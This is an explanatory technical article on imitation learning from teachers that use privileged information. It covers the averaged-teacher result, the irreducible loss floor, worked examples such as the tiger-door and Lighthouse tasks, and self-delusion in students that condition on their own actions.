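# Training a policy to imitate labels that use information it will not have

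## Imitation, labels and privileged information

Imitation learning trains a model, the student, to act by copying a teacher. Engineers record what the teacher did in many situations and train the student to reproduce those actions, which serve as labels. The teacher can be a person, a planning program or another trained model. It often acts on privileged information, meaning facts that influence the labels but that the student never receives. In a driving simulator, for example, the teacher can get a map of every nearby car while the student gets only a camera feed.

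A policy is a rule for choosing actions. At each moment it takes in an observation $o$ and assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid o)$ to each available action $a$. A language model is a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The observation usually includes only part of the state of the world. For example, the image from a car's single forward-facing camera doesn't show a cyclist hidden behind a bus.

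In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, and each step also gives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode, $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that raise the return on average.

Imitation can do without the reward. In behavioural cloning, the simplest method that Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) cover in their survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, the whole exercise is ordinary supervised learning: observations are the inputs and the teacher's actions are the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy. If the teacher gives action $a$ the probability $q(a)$, the student's loss in that situation is

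$$\ell = -\sum_a q(a)\,\log \pi(a \mid o),$$

and training minimises its average over the data. When the teacher names a single action, the sum shrinks to minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to that action. With logarithms to base 2, a student that gave it probability 1 loses nothing, one that gave it a half loses 1 bit, and one that gave it a quarter loses 2. The formula has no term for reward, and none for the teacher's reasons. A label worked out from a secret map enters the loss exactly as a label worked out from the camera image would.

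### Whose situations the student trains on

That loss is an average over some set of situations. Off-policy training uses situations that someone else reached, typically in the teacher's recorded runs. In on-policy training, the student acts and the teacher labels the situations the student reaches. The distinction hardly matters for handwriting, because misreading one digit does not change the next one. But when a car drifts towards the kerb, its next observations come from near the kerb, and a competent teacher's recordings contain few of those. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, describe how one mistake can lead a cloned policy into situations that its training data never covered, where it makes further mistakes.

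The standard remedy is DAgger (short for "data aggregation"), which lets the student act and then asks the teacher what the student should have done in each state. In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated car off-policy first and then with DAgger. The DAgger stage alone reached the same final accuracy, but more slowly. DAgger requires a teacher that can label the states the student reaches. A recording of a human drive has no labels for being stuck at a junction if the human never got stuck there, whereas a program with access to the simulator can label any state, which is one reason to use a privileged teacher.

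### Two quantities from information theory

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose that in some situation the teacher swerves left 90% of the time and right 10%, while the student does each half the time. The divergence from teacher to student is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.53$ bits. The student's cross-entropy loss is 1 bit, and the remaining 0.47 bits come from the teacher's own randomness, which training the student does not change. Minimising cross-entropy is therefore equivalent to minimising this divergence.

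The figure depends on the order, and is about 0.74 bits with the student first. Osa and colleagues illustrate that when a restricted model has to fit a target with two peaks, teacher-first fitting spreads the student across both peaks, while student-first fitting concentrates it on one.

The conditional mutual information $I(A;Z \mid O)$ measures how much learning the privileged information $Z$ would reduce uncertainty about the teacher's action $A$, on average, for someone who already has the student's observation $O$. It equals $H(A \mid O) - H(A \mid O,Z)$, where $H$ is the uncertainty in bits.

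For example, a car in fog approaches an obstacle that is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a teacher that reads the simulator's map always swerves to the clear side. The camera image alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the teacher's choice, and adding the map removes it, so the conditional mutual information between the choice and the map, given the image, is 1 bit. If the fog lifts half the time and the camera then shows the obstacle, the map adds no information in those cases and the average drops to half a bit.

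If the quantity is zero, the student can in principle copy the teacher perfectly, even if the teacher has much more information. Otherwise, no student can, whatever its size, and the closest it can get under the cross-entropy loss is the averaged teacher, which is the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the observation does not determine.

### Four sources of privilege

In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) define privileged information as information that is available at the training stage but not at the test stage. They add that it exists for almost any learning problem, which seems right. Most cases come from four sources.

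Hidden state is the most common kind of privileged information in robotics. Chen and colleagues built a teacher that reads a ground-truth map covering 64 by 64 metres, with separate layers for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The student gets one camera image, its own speed and a command such as "turn left". Giving the teacher the exact position of every obstacle takes no extra work, since the simulator already tracks it. Weihs and colleagues mention an even simpler teacher for indoor navigation, a shortest-path algorithm that has the full graph of which places connect to which.

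Suppose somebody wants to train a policy that trades a currency every evening. The historical record includes the next day's rate, so a short program can label each past evening "buy" or "sell" without error. These labels are fine for forecasting, because a model that fits them learns the odds of a rise, but they are stranger as actions to copy, because nobody trading on those evenings could have known which action was right. Vapnik and Izmailov also use exchange rates as an example, along with surgery, where the task is to predict a patient's condition three weeks after an operation, and the files of past patients record the complications and symptoms that came in between.

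For language models, the privileged information can be a reference answer. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses mathematical problems that come with worked solutions. The same model is the teacher when its input includes both the problem and the solution, and the student when its input is the problem alone.

The last source is an evaluator's private knowledge. A pathologist describes a biopsy image in terms of what the cells are doing, with phrases like "aggressive proliferation", while the software meant to replace the consultation has only pixels. Vapnik and Izmailov remark that the pathologist has a rule for telling cancer from healthy tissue but could not write it down. A person who grades a model's answers using a specialist's training, or knowledge of how the case turned out, similarly relies on information the model lacks.

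Whether the input already contains the privileged information probably matters more than which of the four sources that information comes from. Vapnik and Izmailov point out that no rule built on the pathologist's reports can beat the best possible rule built on the images, because all the information in a report came from the image. A student with enough examples could learn to extract it. The currency trader's case is different because today's chart contains little or no information about tomorrow's exchange rate. If the image determines the report, labels based on the report have zero conditional mutual information with it, given the image. The trading labels have close to one bit of mutual information with tomorrow's rate, given today's chart, assuming that the market is about as unpredictable as a coin toss. A pathologist who has also read the patient's file falls somewhere between these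 cases, because the file can contain information that the image does not.

### Why use a teacher that knows too much

Researchers train policies on privileged labels mostly because the labels are easy to produce. Chen and colleagues trained a privileged teacher on about four hours of simulated driving by a handwritten autopilot, and the teacher could then label every new state the student got into. It could also label each state for all possible commands at once, giving the correct path for turning left, turning right and going straight from the same spot.

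Every step also gets a label, so the training signal is dense. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, first tried to train a four-legged robot on rough ground by reinforcement learning alone. It did not learn to walk within a reasonable time, and they attribute this to the sparse signal. A teacher given the true terrain shape and foot contacts learned quickly, and the robot's real controller then learned from the teacher. Language models have a similar problem. Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that in the usual reinforcement learning, a single reward at the end has to account for hundreds of tokens, whereas an informed teacher supplies a target at every token.

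The labels are also accurate, at least by the teacher's standard. A shortest-path program does not take wrong turns. Chen and colleagues give another reason why two stages of imitation should work better than one. Learning to drive from a camera combines two hard problems, seeing and acting. Their teacher only has to learn to act, and the student can then concentrate on learning to see.

### From support vector machines to language models

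The idea entered machine learning through classification, not control. Vladimir Vapnik sketched it in 2006 as learning with "hidden information", and Vapnik and Vashist (2009) developed it into algorithms in *A new learning paradigm*. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides on the 2009 paper, describes one of their examples. The task was to tell handwritten fives from eights in tiny images, and the privileged information was an independent expert's poetic descriptions of the digits. The experimenters converted the descriptions into 21 numerical features, including "aggressiveness" and "stability".

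The method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine, which separates two classes by drawing a boundary between them. When the classes overlap, the machine must also estimate a "slack" for each training example, roughly how far that example sits on the wrong side, so there are more unknowns than examples. If a teacher could supply the slacks, the bound on the error would shrink in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ examples instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Vapnik and Izmailov estimate that 320 examples would then give a bound of the same order as 100,000 examples without the slacks. No real teacher knows the slacks, so SVM+ estimates them from the privileged description. In effect, it uses the pathologist's report to identify the hard cases, and the boundary does not have to bend to fit them. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) sets out conditions that the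 privileged information must satisfy before it leads to faster learning.

In SVM+ the target is still the true answer, cancer or no cancer. That changed when Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, joined Vapnik's idea to distillation, a technique from Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in which a small model learns to match the output probabilities of a large one. Their "generalized distillation" has three steps. First train a teacher on the privileged descriptions alone. Then have it produce soft labels, that is, probabilities rather than verdicts. Finally train a student, which receives only the ordinary inputs, on the loss

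$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda\,\ell(s, \hat{y}),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the student's prediction, $y$ the true label, $s$ the teacher's soft label and $\ell$ the cross-entropy. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, which ignores the teacher, to 1, which is pure imitation. Lopez-Paz and colleagues regard it as a safety valve, since a student with a poor teacher can fall back on the true labels. Policies often have no such fallback. The camera-driven student in *Learning by cheating* trained on its teacher's outputs and nothing else.

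It still achieved a 100% success rate on every task of the original benchmark for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The walking robot's result was even better, because it worked outdoors. Lee and colleagues sent two robots through four one-hour missions in an underground competition, and the controller never failed. It had no camera and relied on joint sensors and a motion sensor, but the student had a long history of those readings, which helped a lot. When a foot caught on a step, the robot detected this from the readings and lifted the foot over.

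In both projects, the student's own sensors picked up much of the information that the simulator gave the teacher. The image showed the other cars, and the jolts in the legs reflected the terrain. These are good results, but they are little evidence of how well a student can imitate labels that depend on tomorrow's prices, which it can't observe.

The language-model methods of 2026 are harder to classify. Robert and Qader trace them to the 2009 work and count more than two hundred papers by August 2026. The privileged input started with reference solutions and now also includes error messages from running code, a judge's assessment, source documents and summaries of past attempts. A good enough mathematician could derive a worked solution from the problem, so it resembles the pathologist's report. But a problem can have several solutions, and *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) observes that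 the standard method computes the target at every token from one of them. The student cannot derive which one the dataset contains. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites a warning from other work that information specific to a single problem may not transfer reliably to a student that lacks it.

Osa and colleagues gave a small example in 2018 of how a student can go wrong when the extra information is gone. A human demonstrator walks around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it when there is no obstacle.

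## What a student learns when it cannot see what its teacher sees

Suppose the obstacle in that last example stood in the demonstrator's way on 30% of the recorded walks. The robot's sensors give the same readings with or without it, so the robot's policy must be the same in both cases. The policy that best fits the recordings takes the detour at random 30% of the time, whether or not the obstacle is there.

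### The averaged teacher

The same arithmetic works for any teacher and any hidden information. Let $o$ be the student's observation and $z$ the privileged information. The teacher acts according to $\pi_T(a \mid o,z)$ and the student according to $\pi_S(a \mid o)$. The cross-entropy loss, averaged over training situations, is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{o,z}\Big[-\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid o,z)\,\log \pi_S(a \mid o)\Big].$$

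For a given observation the student has one distribution over actions, whatever $z$ happens to be. The logarithm therefore stays fixed while $z$ varies, and the average over $z$ affects only the teacher's term:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[-\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid o)\,\log \pi_S(a \mid o)\Big], \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_T(a \mid o,z) \mid o\big].$$

The distribution $\bar\pi$ is the averaged teacher. The student's loss is now a cross-entropy against $\bar\pi$, which by Gibbs' inequality is smallest when $\pi_S = \bar\pi$.

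Weihs and colleagues call this policy averaging and prove it for a student flexible enough to represent any policy over its observations. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020) proved the same result concurrently in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state.) They describe the result as inference, since the student in effect works out how likely each hidden state is, given what it sees, and mixes the teacher's actions in those proportions. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, apply the argument to language models, where $z$ is a worked solution and the best next-token prediction is an average over the solutions that might have come with the problem.

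The proportions come from the training situations. The same observation may go with different hidden states depending on whether the teacher or the student collected those situations. This matters once the student's observations include its own past actions.

### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

How badly does the averaged teacher fit the labels? Yang and colleagues give a short derivation. Start with the divergence from teacher to student in one situation and insert the averaged teacher into the logarithm:

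$$\log\frac{\pi_T(a \mid o,z)}{\pi_S(a \mid o)} = \log\frac{\pi_T(a \mid o,z)}{\bar\pi(a \mid o)} + \log\frac{\bar\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi_S(a \mid o)}.$$

Now average both terms over the teacher's actions and over $z$. The term with $\pi_T$ over $\bar\pi$ becomes the average divergence between what the teacher does when it knows $z$ and what it does on average, which is another way to write the mutual information $I(A;Z \mid O)$. The other logarithm does not contain $z$, so its average is simply the divergence from the averaged teacher to the student. Cross-entropy also counts the teacher's own randomness, so the whole loss is

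$$L = H(A \mid O,Z) + I(A;Z \mid O) + \mathbb{E}_o\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_S)\big].$$

Only the last term depends on the student, so more data, a bigger network or longer training can reduce that term to zero but cannot change the other two.

For the car in fog, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. A student that swerves each way half the time therefore has a loss of exactly 1 bit, which training cannot reduce. A student that swerves left 90% of the time has a loss of about 1.74 bits, and training can remove about 0.74 bits of it.

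Yang and colleagues looked for this floor by tracking the divergence between teacher and student while training a language model on its own responses. The divergence fell steadily when the teacher was a separate, larger model that received the same input as the student. When the teacher was a copy of the student that also received a worked solution, the divergence dipped for a few steps and then levelled off near its starting value. The formula predicts this plateau, although an optimiser that had stalled for another reason could produce a similar curve.

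The floor applies to new situations, but not necessarily to the training set. If every problem in a dataset comes with exactly one solution, a large enough student could memorise which solution goes with which problem and push its training loss below the floor, but this would not help it on new problems.

The derivation depends on the teacher coming first in the divergence, as it does in cross-entropy. If the student comes first, the best fit is a geometric average of the teacher's distributions, rescaled to sum to 1. This average gives almost no weight to an action that the teacher avoids in even one of the possible hidden states. If the teacher is certain of its action in each hidden state but those actions conflict, as in the fog, every student's loss is infinite.

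### Squared error gives the mean action

Steering angles and joint positions are continuous, and engineers often train on them with squared error. The student then outputs a single number $f(o)$, and for a given observation the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - f(o))^2 \mid o\big] = \mathrm{Var}(a \mid o) + \big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid o] - f(o)\big)^2.$$

The student cannot control the variance, just as it could not control the mutual information discussed above. The best it can do is output the mean of the teacher's actions.

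Suppose a fallen tree blocks the middle of a road, with a clear verge on one side and a ditch on the other. The teacher has a map that shows which side is which, and it steers 30 degrees left or right to reach the verge. The student cannot tell the sides apart, and the verge is on the left as often as on the right. If the student is trained with cross-entropy on a list of separate steering commands, it turns left or right at random and ends up in the ditch half the time. If it is trained with squared error, it learns the mean of the teacher's two actions, so it steers at 0 degrees, which the teacher never does, and hits the tree every time.

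Replacing squared error with KL divergence does not necessarily help. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) note in *Student-Informed Teacher Training* that when teacher and student both output a bell curve of the same fixed width, the KL divergence between them reduces to a constant plus the squared distance between their means, scaled by that width. The averaged teacher at the fallen tree has two peaks, which a single bell curve cannot represent, so the student settles between them.

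### Two doors

The drop in reward can be far larger than the loss suggests. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of a classic puzzle. An agent faces two doors, one with gold behind it and the other with a tiger, and each door is equally likely to have the gold. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives -100. The agent can listen for the tiger before opening either door, which gives a reward of -1, and in the simplest version listening always reveals where the tiger is.

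A teacher that already knows where the gold is opens that door and earns 10. It never listens, because listening would reduce its return by 1 and reveal nothing new. Across its recordings, the teacher opens each door half the time, so a clone that cannot see where the gold is does the same. The clone's expected return is $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45$. The best policy without the teacher's knowledge is to listen and then open the right door, which earns 9. The clone therefore earns 55 less than its teacher, but only 1 of that 55 is unavoidable without the teacher's knowledge.

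There are two separate failures here, and they are hard to tell apart when the odds are even. Suppose instead that the gold is behind door one 90% of the time, and everyone knows it.

| Policy | Return at even odds | Return when door one has the gold 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Informed teacher | 10 | 10 |
| Listen, then open the right door | 9 | 9 |
| Always open door one | −45 | −1 |
| Clone of the informed teacher | −45 | −9.8 |

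The clone opens door two in 10% of episodes because its teacher did, but the teacher did so when the gold was there, while the clone does so at random. It therefore picks the right door only 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), compared with 90% if it always opened door one. This randomness lowers its expected reward by 8.8. An easy partial remedy is to have the clone take its most probable action instead of sampling, though this gains nothing when the gold is equally likely to be behind either door.

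The remaining 10 points come from never listening, and there is no such remedy for that. The averaged teacher mixes the teacher's actions across the hidden states. If the teacher never listens in any of them, the average gives listening a probability of zero, however the hidden states are weighted. Making the clone listen once might not be enough either. The teacher's recordings contain no episode in which anybody had just listened, so the clone might be unable to use the answer.

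The student also fails to learn to hedge, just as it fails to learn to gather information. When the state is hidden, the sensible choice is sometimes a safe action that works reasonably well in every possible state, but a teacher that knows the state has no reason to choose it. The currency trader's labels, for example, are always "buy" or "sell" and never "stay out", so a student that cannot predict the rate will trade more or less at random every evening and pay the dealing costs.

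Warrington and colleagues built one small gridworld for each case. In both, the reward is −2 for each move, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting the hazard. In Frozen Lake, a patch of weak ice lies on one of nine interior squares, and only the teacher knows which. The teacher crosses the ice and gets a return of 10.66. A student should walk around the lake, for a return of 4, but a clone trained to imitate the teacher crosses directly, as the teacher does, and gets −26.6. In Tiger Door, pressing a button reveals the hazard. The best student policy presses it and gets a return of 2, while the clone heads straight for a possible goal without pressing it and gets −54. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the student's observations also failed to find a good policy within the experiment's budget.

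Weihs and colleagues give a sharper example of a missing hedge, which they call PoisonedDoors. One of four doors opens only with a fixed ten-digit code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the door that gives 2 changes each episode. The teacher knows which door this is and opens it. The averaged teacher picks among the three at random, for an expected return of $(2 - 2 - 2)/3 \approx -0.67$. The imitation methods in the experiment scored about −0.6, which is slightly high because the scores are for the best of ten settings. Reinforcement learning without a teacher did better even though it never learned the task, because it scored 0, the reward for entering a wrong code.

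They also used a less artificial task, finding a way through a 25 by 25 maze of walls, to test what happens when the teacher never shows the student how to gather information. The best pure imitation method scored 0.96 out of 1 in the ordinary maze. In another version, the maze is dark until the agent uses a light switch, and the teacher, a shortest-path program that has the whole map, never uses it. The best pure imitation score in that version was 0.11. The maze size and the number of walls were the same, so the darkness and the unused switch probably caused the drop.

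Vuorio and colleagues give the example of fruit pickers who judge ripeness partly by touch. A robot with only a camera should turn a fruit around to see the other side when it is unsure, but the pickers never demonstrate that. A robot that copies them will pick fruit that looks ripe from the front without checking the other side.

### The Lighthouse gridworld

In the doors example the teacher knows everything. The Lighthouse tasks of Weihs and colleagues are useful because the difference in knowledge is adjustable.

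In the one-dimensional version, an agent starts in the middle of a row of squares numbered from $-N$ to $N$. The goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only $i$ squares in each direction, but it remembers everything it has seen. A sensible student picks a direction, walks until the end comes into view, and turns back if the goal is not there.

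The clone does something much worse. Until it has seen an end, it has no evidence about where the goal is. In half of the training situations with that observation the teacher went left, and in the other half right. So the averaged teacher tosses a coin at every step. Weihs and colleagues prove that the clone matches its teacher exactly when one of the ends has come into view, and moves left or right with probability one half before that. (They assume that every state is equally common in training.)

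Suppose $N = 10$ and the student can see one square ahead. The teacher needs 10 steps. A sensible student needs 19 on average, 10 if it guessed right and 28 if it guessed wrong. The clone wanders at random until it is 9 squares from the start, which takes 81 steps on average, and then needs another 10, for a total of 91. The wandering time grows with the square of the distance, so the gap would be far larger in a row ten times as long. Here, too, the teacher demonstrates every action the student needs, but the clone fails because it makes a new guess at each step instead of committing to one.

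Weihs and colleagues used a square grid with the goal in one of the four corners. The student sees a window that reaches $i$ squares in every direction, and the teacher sees one that reaches $j$. Each teacher is the best possible policy for its own window, so a teacher with a short range also has to search for the goal. For each pair of ranges, the researchers trained 25 students by behavioural cloning and ran each student for 200 episodes, counting the steps to the goal.

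Students came close to the best possible episode length when they could see as far as their teacher. Even a small increase in the teacher's range made them dramatically slower. For a given student, only the teacher had changed, and it had improved, since a policy that sees farther finds the corner sooner. The students may have slowed so sharply because a teacher that sees slightly farther turns away from an empty corner just before the student can see that it is empty, so the turn looks arbitrary to the student when it matters most.

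The largest differences in range did not always produce the worst students. Weihs and colleagues attribute this to the training situations, which change as the student learns, while the theory assumes they are fixed. Even when student and teacher could both see 5 squares, only 52% of the cloned students came within 5% of the best possible performance in the time allowed, compared with all of them when both could see 1 square or 15. So some of the trouble in this gridworld is ordinary difficulty in training. But Weihs and colleagues chose the learning rate to suit cloning, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the effect of the teacher's range.

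### When the gap is zero

Perfect copying requires $I(A;Z \mid O) = 0$, which means that the teacher's action is independent of $z$ once $o$ is known:

$$\pi_T(a \mid o,z) = \bar\pi(a \mid o) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ that can occur with } o.$$

In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) give the condition in this form and point out that it fails whenever two states look identical to the student, both sometimes occur, and the teacher acts differently in them.

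By contrast, there is no gap if a driving teacher knows the position of every vehicle in the city but brakes only for those the student's camera can see. There is also no gap when the observation determines $z$, as the biopsy image determines the pathologist's report.

Warrington and colleagues prove that when the condition holds for an optimal teacher, imitation gives the student the best policy it could have, provided the student is flexible enough and training is exact. The student then earns as much reward as the teacher, which has more information and uses it perfectly, so no policy restricted to the student's observations can do better.

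Nearly satisfying the condition is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Messikommer and colleagues, like Mammadov and colleagues, cite a general bound from earlier work. If the average divergence between teacher and student is at most $\varepsilon$, and no single reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, then

$$J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_S) \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and the common choice $\gamma = 0.99$, two policies can never differ by more than 200 in return. The bound drops below 200 only when $\varepsilon$ is under 0.00005, which is a very close match. Warrington and colleagues make the same point more bluntly: any divergence above zero is compatible with an arbitrarily low reward. Making the tiger cost a million instead of a hundred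 leaves the clone's imitation loss as it was.

### When the gap is harmless

In practice many students do well with teachers that know more than they do, and there are a few different reasons for this.

A student can often work out the hidden state from its history. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) measures how well it can do so using decodability error. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability of the most likely hidden state given everything the student has observed, averaged over episodes. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, a student that averages the teacher's action probabilities over the possible hidden states, weighted by their likelihood given its history, loses at most twice the sum of these errors compared with the teacher. A student that is on average 99.9% sure of the state at each of 100 steps therefore loses at most 0.2. *Provable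 Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that the data and computation needed to copy a privileged teacher grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, for a class of problems in which, roughly, the history determines the state exactly.

Song and colleagues tested the idea on simulated walking bodies, including a dog and a humanoid, with students that acted on their three most recent observations. The students made some errors in recovering the state, mostly in the early steps of an episode. As the researchers added random noise to the motors, copying a privileged teacher became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning. In their theory, each new observation adds to what the student knows when the body moves predictably, but random disturbances keep creating uncertainty that past observations cannot resolve.

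A gap also does little damage when the teacher's actions barely depend on the part of the state the student cannot see. If a walking teacher makes almost the same movement whether the ground is one centimetre higher or lower, the student hardly needs to know which. Song and colleagues found some support for this. Teachers trained with extra motor noise could produce better students, and those students predicted their teachers' actions more accurately, as one would expect if training with noise makes a policy less sensitive to small differences in state.

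Finally, guessing is sometimes the best the student can do. Suppose that the reward in the puzzle is 0 for opening the wrong door and −20 for listening. The clone still opens a door at random and earns 5 on average where its teacher earns 10, but no policy without the teacher's knowledge can earn more than 5. The imitation loss is 1 bit, the same as in the version where the clone loses 45 on average. The loss measures how unpredictable the teacher is to the student, not the stakes or the alternatives the teacher never showed.

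For the same reason, it matters when the student gets the missing information. A walking robot that misjudges the ground for its first few steps can usually recover once it has felt the terrain. At the two doors, the student acts only once, so it cannot correct a wrong choice.

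## When a student treats its own guesses as evidence

A student that acts many times and remembers what happened can use later observations to work out the hidden state. But its memory also contains its own past actions, which cause a separate problem. In the teacher's recordings, past actions are strong clues to the hidden information because the teacher knew that information when it chose them, so a student with memory learns to use them. When the student later acts alone, the past actions in its memory are its own guesses, which carry no such information.

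### One guess and one sensor reading

Suppose each episode has a fixed context, either A or B with equal probability. The teacher knows the context and always takes the matching action. After each action, a sensor reports the context with 80% accuracy. The student sees the actions and the sensor readings but not the context.

At the first step the clone has no evidence, so it picks at random, as the averaged teacher would. Suppose it picks A and the sensor then reports B. Because the guess was random, the reading is the only evidence about the context, and the probability of context B is 0.8. The clone still picks A again, and an exact clone would do so even after a hundred reports of B.

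The clone has fitted its data perfectly. The trouble is that the same history, action A followed by reading B, has a different meaning depending on who acted:

| | Teacher's recordings | Clone's own first steps |
|---|---|---|
| How often action A and then reading B occurs | 10% of episodes | 25% of episodes |
| How often the context is then B | Never | 80% of the time |

In the recordings, this history arises only when the sensor misreads context A, and the teacher correctly continues with A. The clone has learned to do the same, so it acts correctly in only half of its episodes, however long they last. A student that followed the majority of the readings would be right 80% of the time after one reading and about 90% after three.

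### Conditioning and intervening

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and explains it with a distinction from causal inference. Conditioning on an action means treating it as observed evidence about its causes, while intervening means setting the action from outside, which cuts its link to its usual causes. Seeing a colleague who has read the forecast take an umbrella is evidence that it will rain, but seeing somebody hand the colleague an umbrella at random is not.

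The notation for an intervention is $do(a)$. After one action $a$ and one observation $o$, the two beliefs about the hidden context $z$ are

$$P(z \mid a, o) \propto P(z)\,\pi_T(a \mid z)\,P(o \mid z, a),$$

$$P(z \mid do(a), o) \propto P(z)\,P(o \mid z, a).$$

The two lines differ only in the factor $\pi_T(a \mid z)$, the probability that the teacher would have taken this action in context $z$. It belongs in the calculation only if the teacher acted. In the example above, it is zero for context B, so including it rules out B regardless of the sensor reading. The action still appears in the last factor of both lines, because what the student observes can depend on what it did. A student can therefore learn from the effects of its actions, but not from having chosen them.

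This can happen even when the teacher is imperfect. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The teacher is therefore six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while a pull is three times as likely to pay nothing if the arm isn't the best. A student that conditions on its own actions counts both the pull and the result as evidence. When it pulls an arm and wins nothing, its odds on that arm against any other double, although they should fall to a third because only the result is evidence.

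Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. The student that conditioned on its actions settled on the best arm in one run. In another, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won 5 times. The student that treated its actions as interventions tried more arms early on, and by the end of each run it was pulling the best arm almost every time. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation of the odds does not depend on them.

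The delusion matters less when observations are informative. If the first camera image already shows which task the student faces, its past actions add no information about the task and the two formulas agree. The delusion matters most when the observations are ambiguous and the student cannot collect better ones.

The argument extends to language models, because the people who wrote the training text knew things that the text does not show. When a model writes a sentence about what is on a menu and then conditions on it, it treats the sentence as if it came from somebody who had read the menu. This is one way models come to invent facts. Later training may weaken the effect. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that language models trained further after the initial text-prediction stage recognise their own output and react to it. Such a model could in principle discount its own words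 as evidence, though recognising them does not prove that it does.

### Why the student's own episodes give the right average

On-policy training produces the same result as the do-operator, so engineers don't have to build the operator into the student. The student's best fit is still the teacher averaged over contexts, with each context weighted by its probability given the student's history in the training data. When the teacher generates the histories, the joint probability of context $z$ and a history contains a factor $\pi_T(a_i \mid o_i, z)$ for every past action. When the student generates them, the factor is $\pi_S(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the student's history up to that step. The student doesn't receive $z$, so this factor is the same for every context and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, leaving the interventional weights.

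In the example, on-policy training includes episodes in which the student picked A in context B, and the teacher labels the next step in those episodes "B". After action A and reading B, 80% of the labels the student collects are "B", so it learns to pick B with probability 0.8.

Ortega and colleagues call their version counterfactual teaching. At each step the student predicts the teacher's action, samples its own action from that prediction, and continues the episode from there. The teacher then reveals what it would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the student gave that action. This resembles DAgger, but the reason for using it is different. DAgger's usual benefit shrinks as the student learns to predict the teacher exactly, but when the context is hidden, a student trained on recordings has the wrong beliefs no matter how flexible it is or how much data it gets.

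Recordings alone are not enough to simulate this procedure. Suppose the student guesses A while training on a recording from context B. The recording only contains what happened after the teacher chose B, so it cannot show what would follow A. Switching to another recording that begins with A doesn't help, however large the dataset, because every such recording comes from context A.

Data on the teacher's behaviour do not generally determine the interventional policy, but *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) proves that it can be recovered under certain assumptions, including that the hidden variable stays fixed during an episode. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), methods for problems with such a fixed hidden variable have relied on a demonstrator who can answer queries, a simulator, or both.

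### Catching up with the teacher

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies problems where the student starts out ignorant of the context but keeps learning about it. The student cannot match the teacher at first, but some policy available to it comes arbitrarily close as the history grows, a property the paper calls asymptotic realizability. The paper measures success by the average reward per step as the episode grows ever longer, so a few early mistakes eventually stop mattering if the student can recover from them.

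Their bounds treat the two kinds of training very differently. For on-policy training with a teacher that answers queries, the long-run gap in average reward is at most

$$C \times \text{(the student's eventual error in its own situations)},$$

where $C$ limits how much a single mistake can cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. For off-policy training, the bound adds up the errors from every step of the episode. Some errors at the beginning are unavoidable, since no student knows the context yet, and a cloned student may keep paying for them.

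Swamy and colleagues show with an example that a vanishing error rate is not enough. A student walks beside a cliff, falls at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, and earns nothing after a fall. The risk at each step approaches zero, but the probability that the student has not fallen after $T$ steps is only $1/(T+1)$. This example has no hidden context. On-policy training doesn't help this student either, because $C$ grows with the length of the episode when a mistake is permanent.

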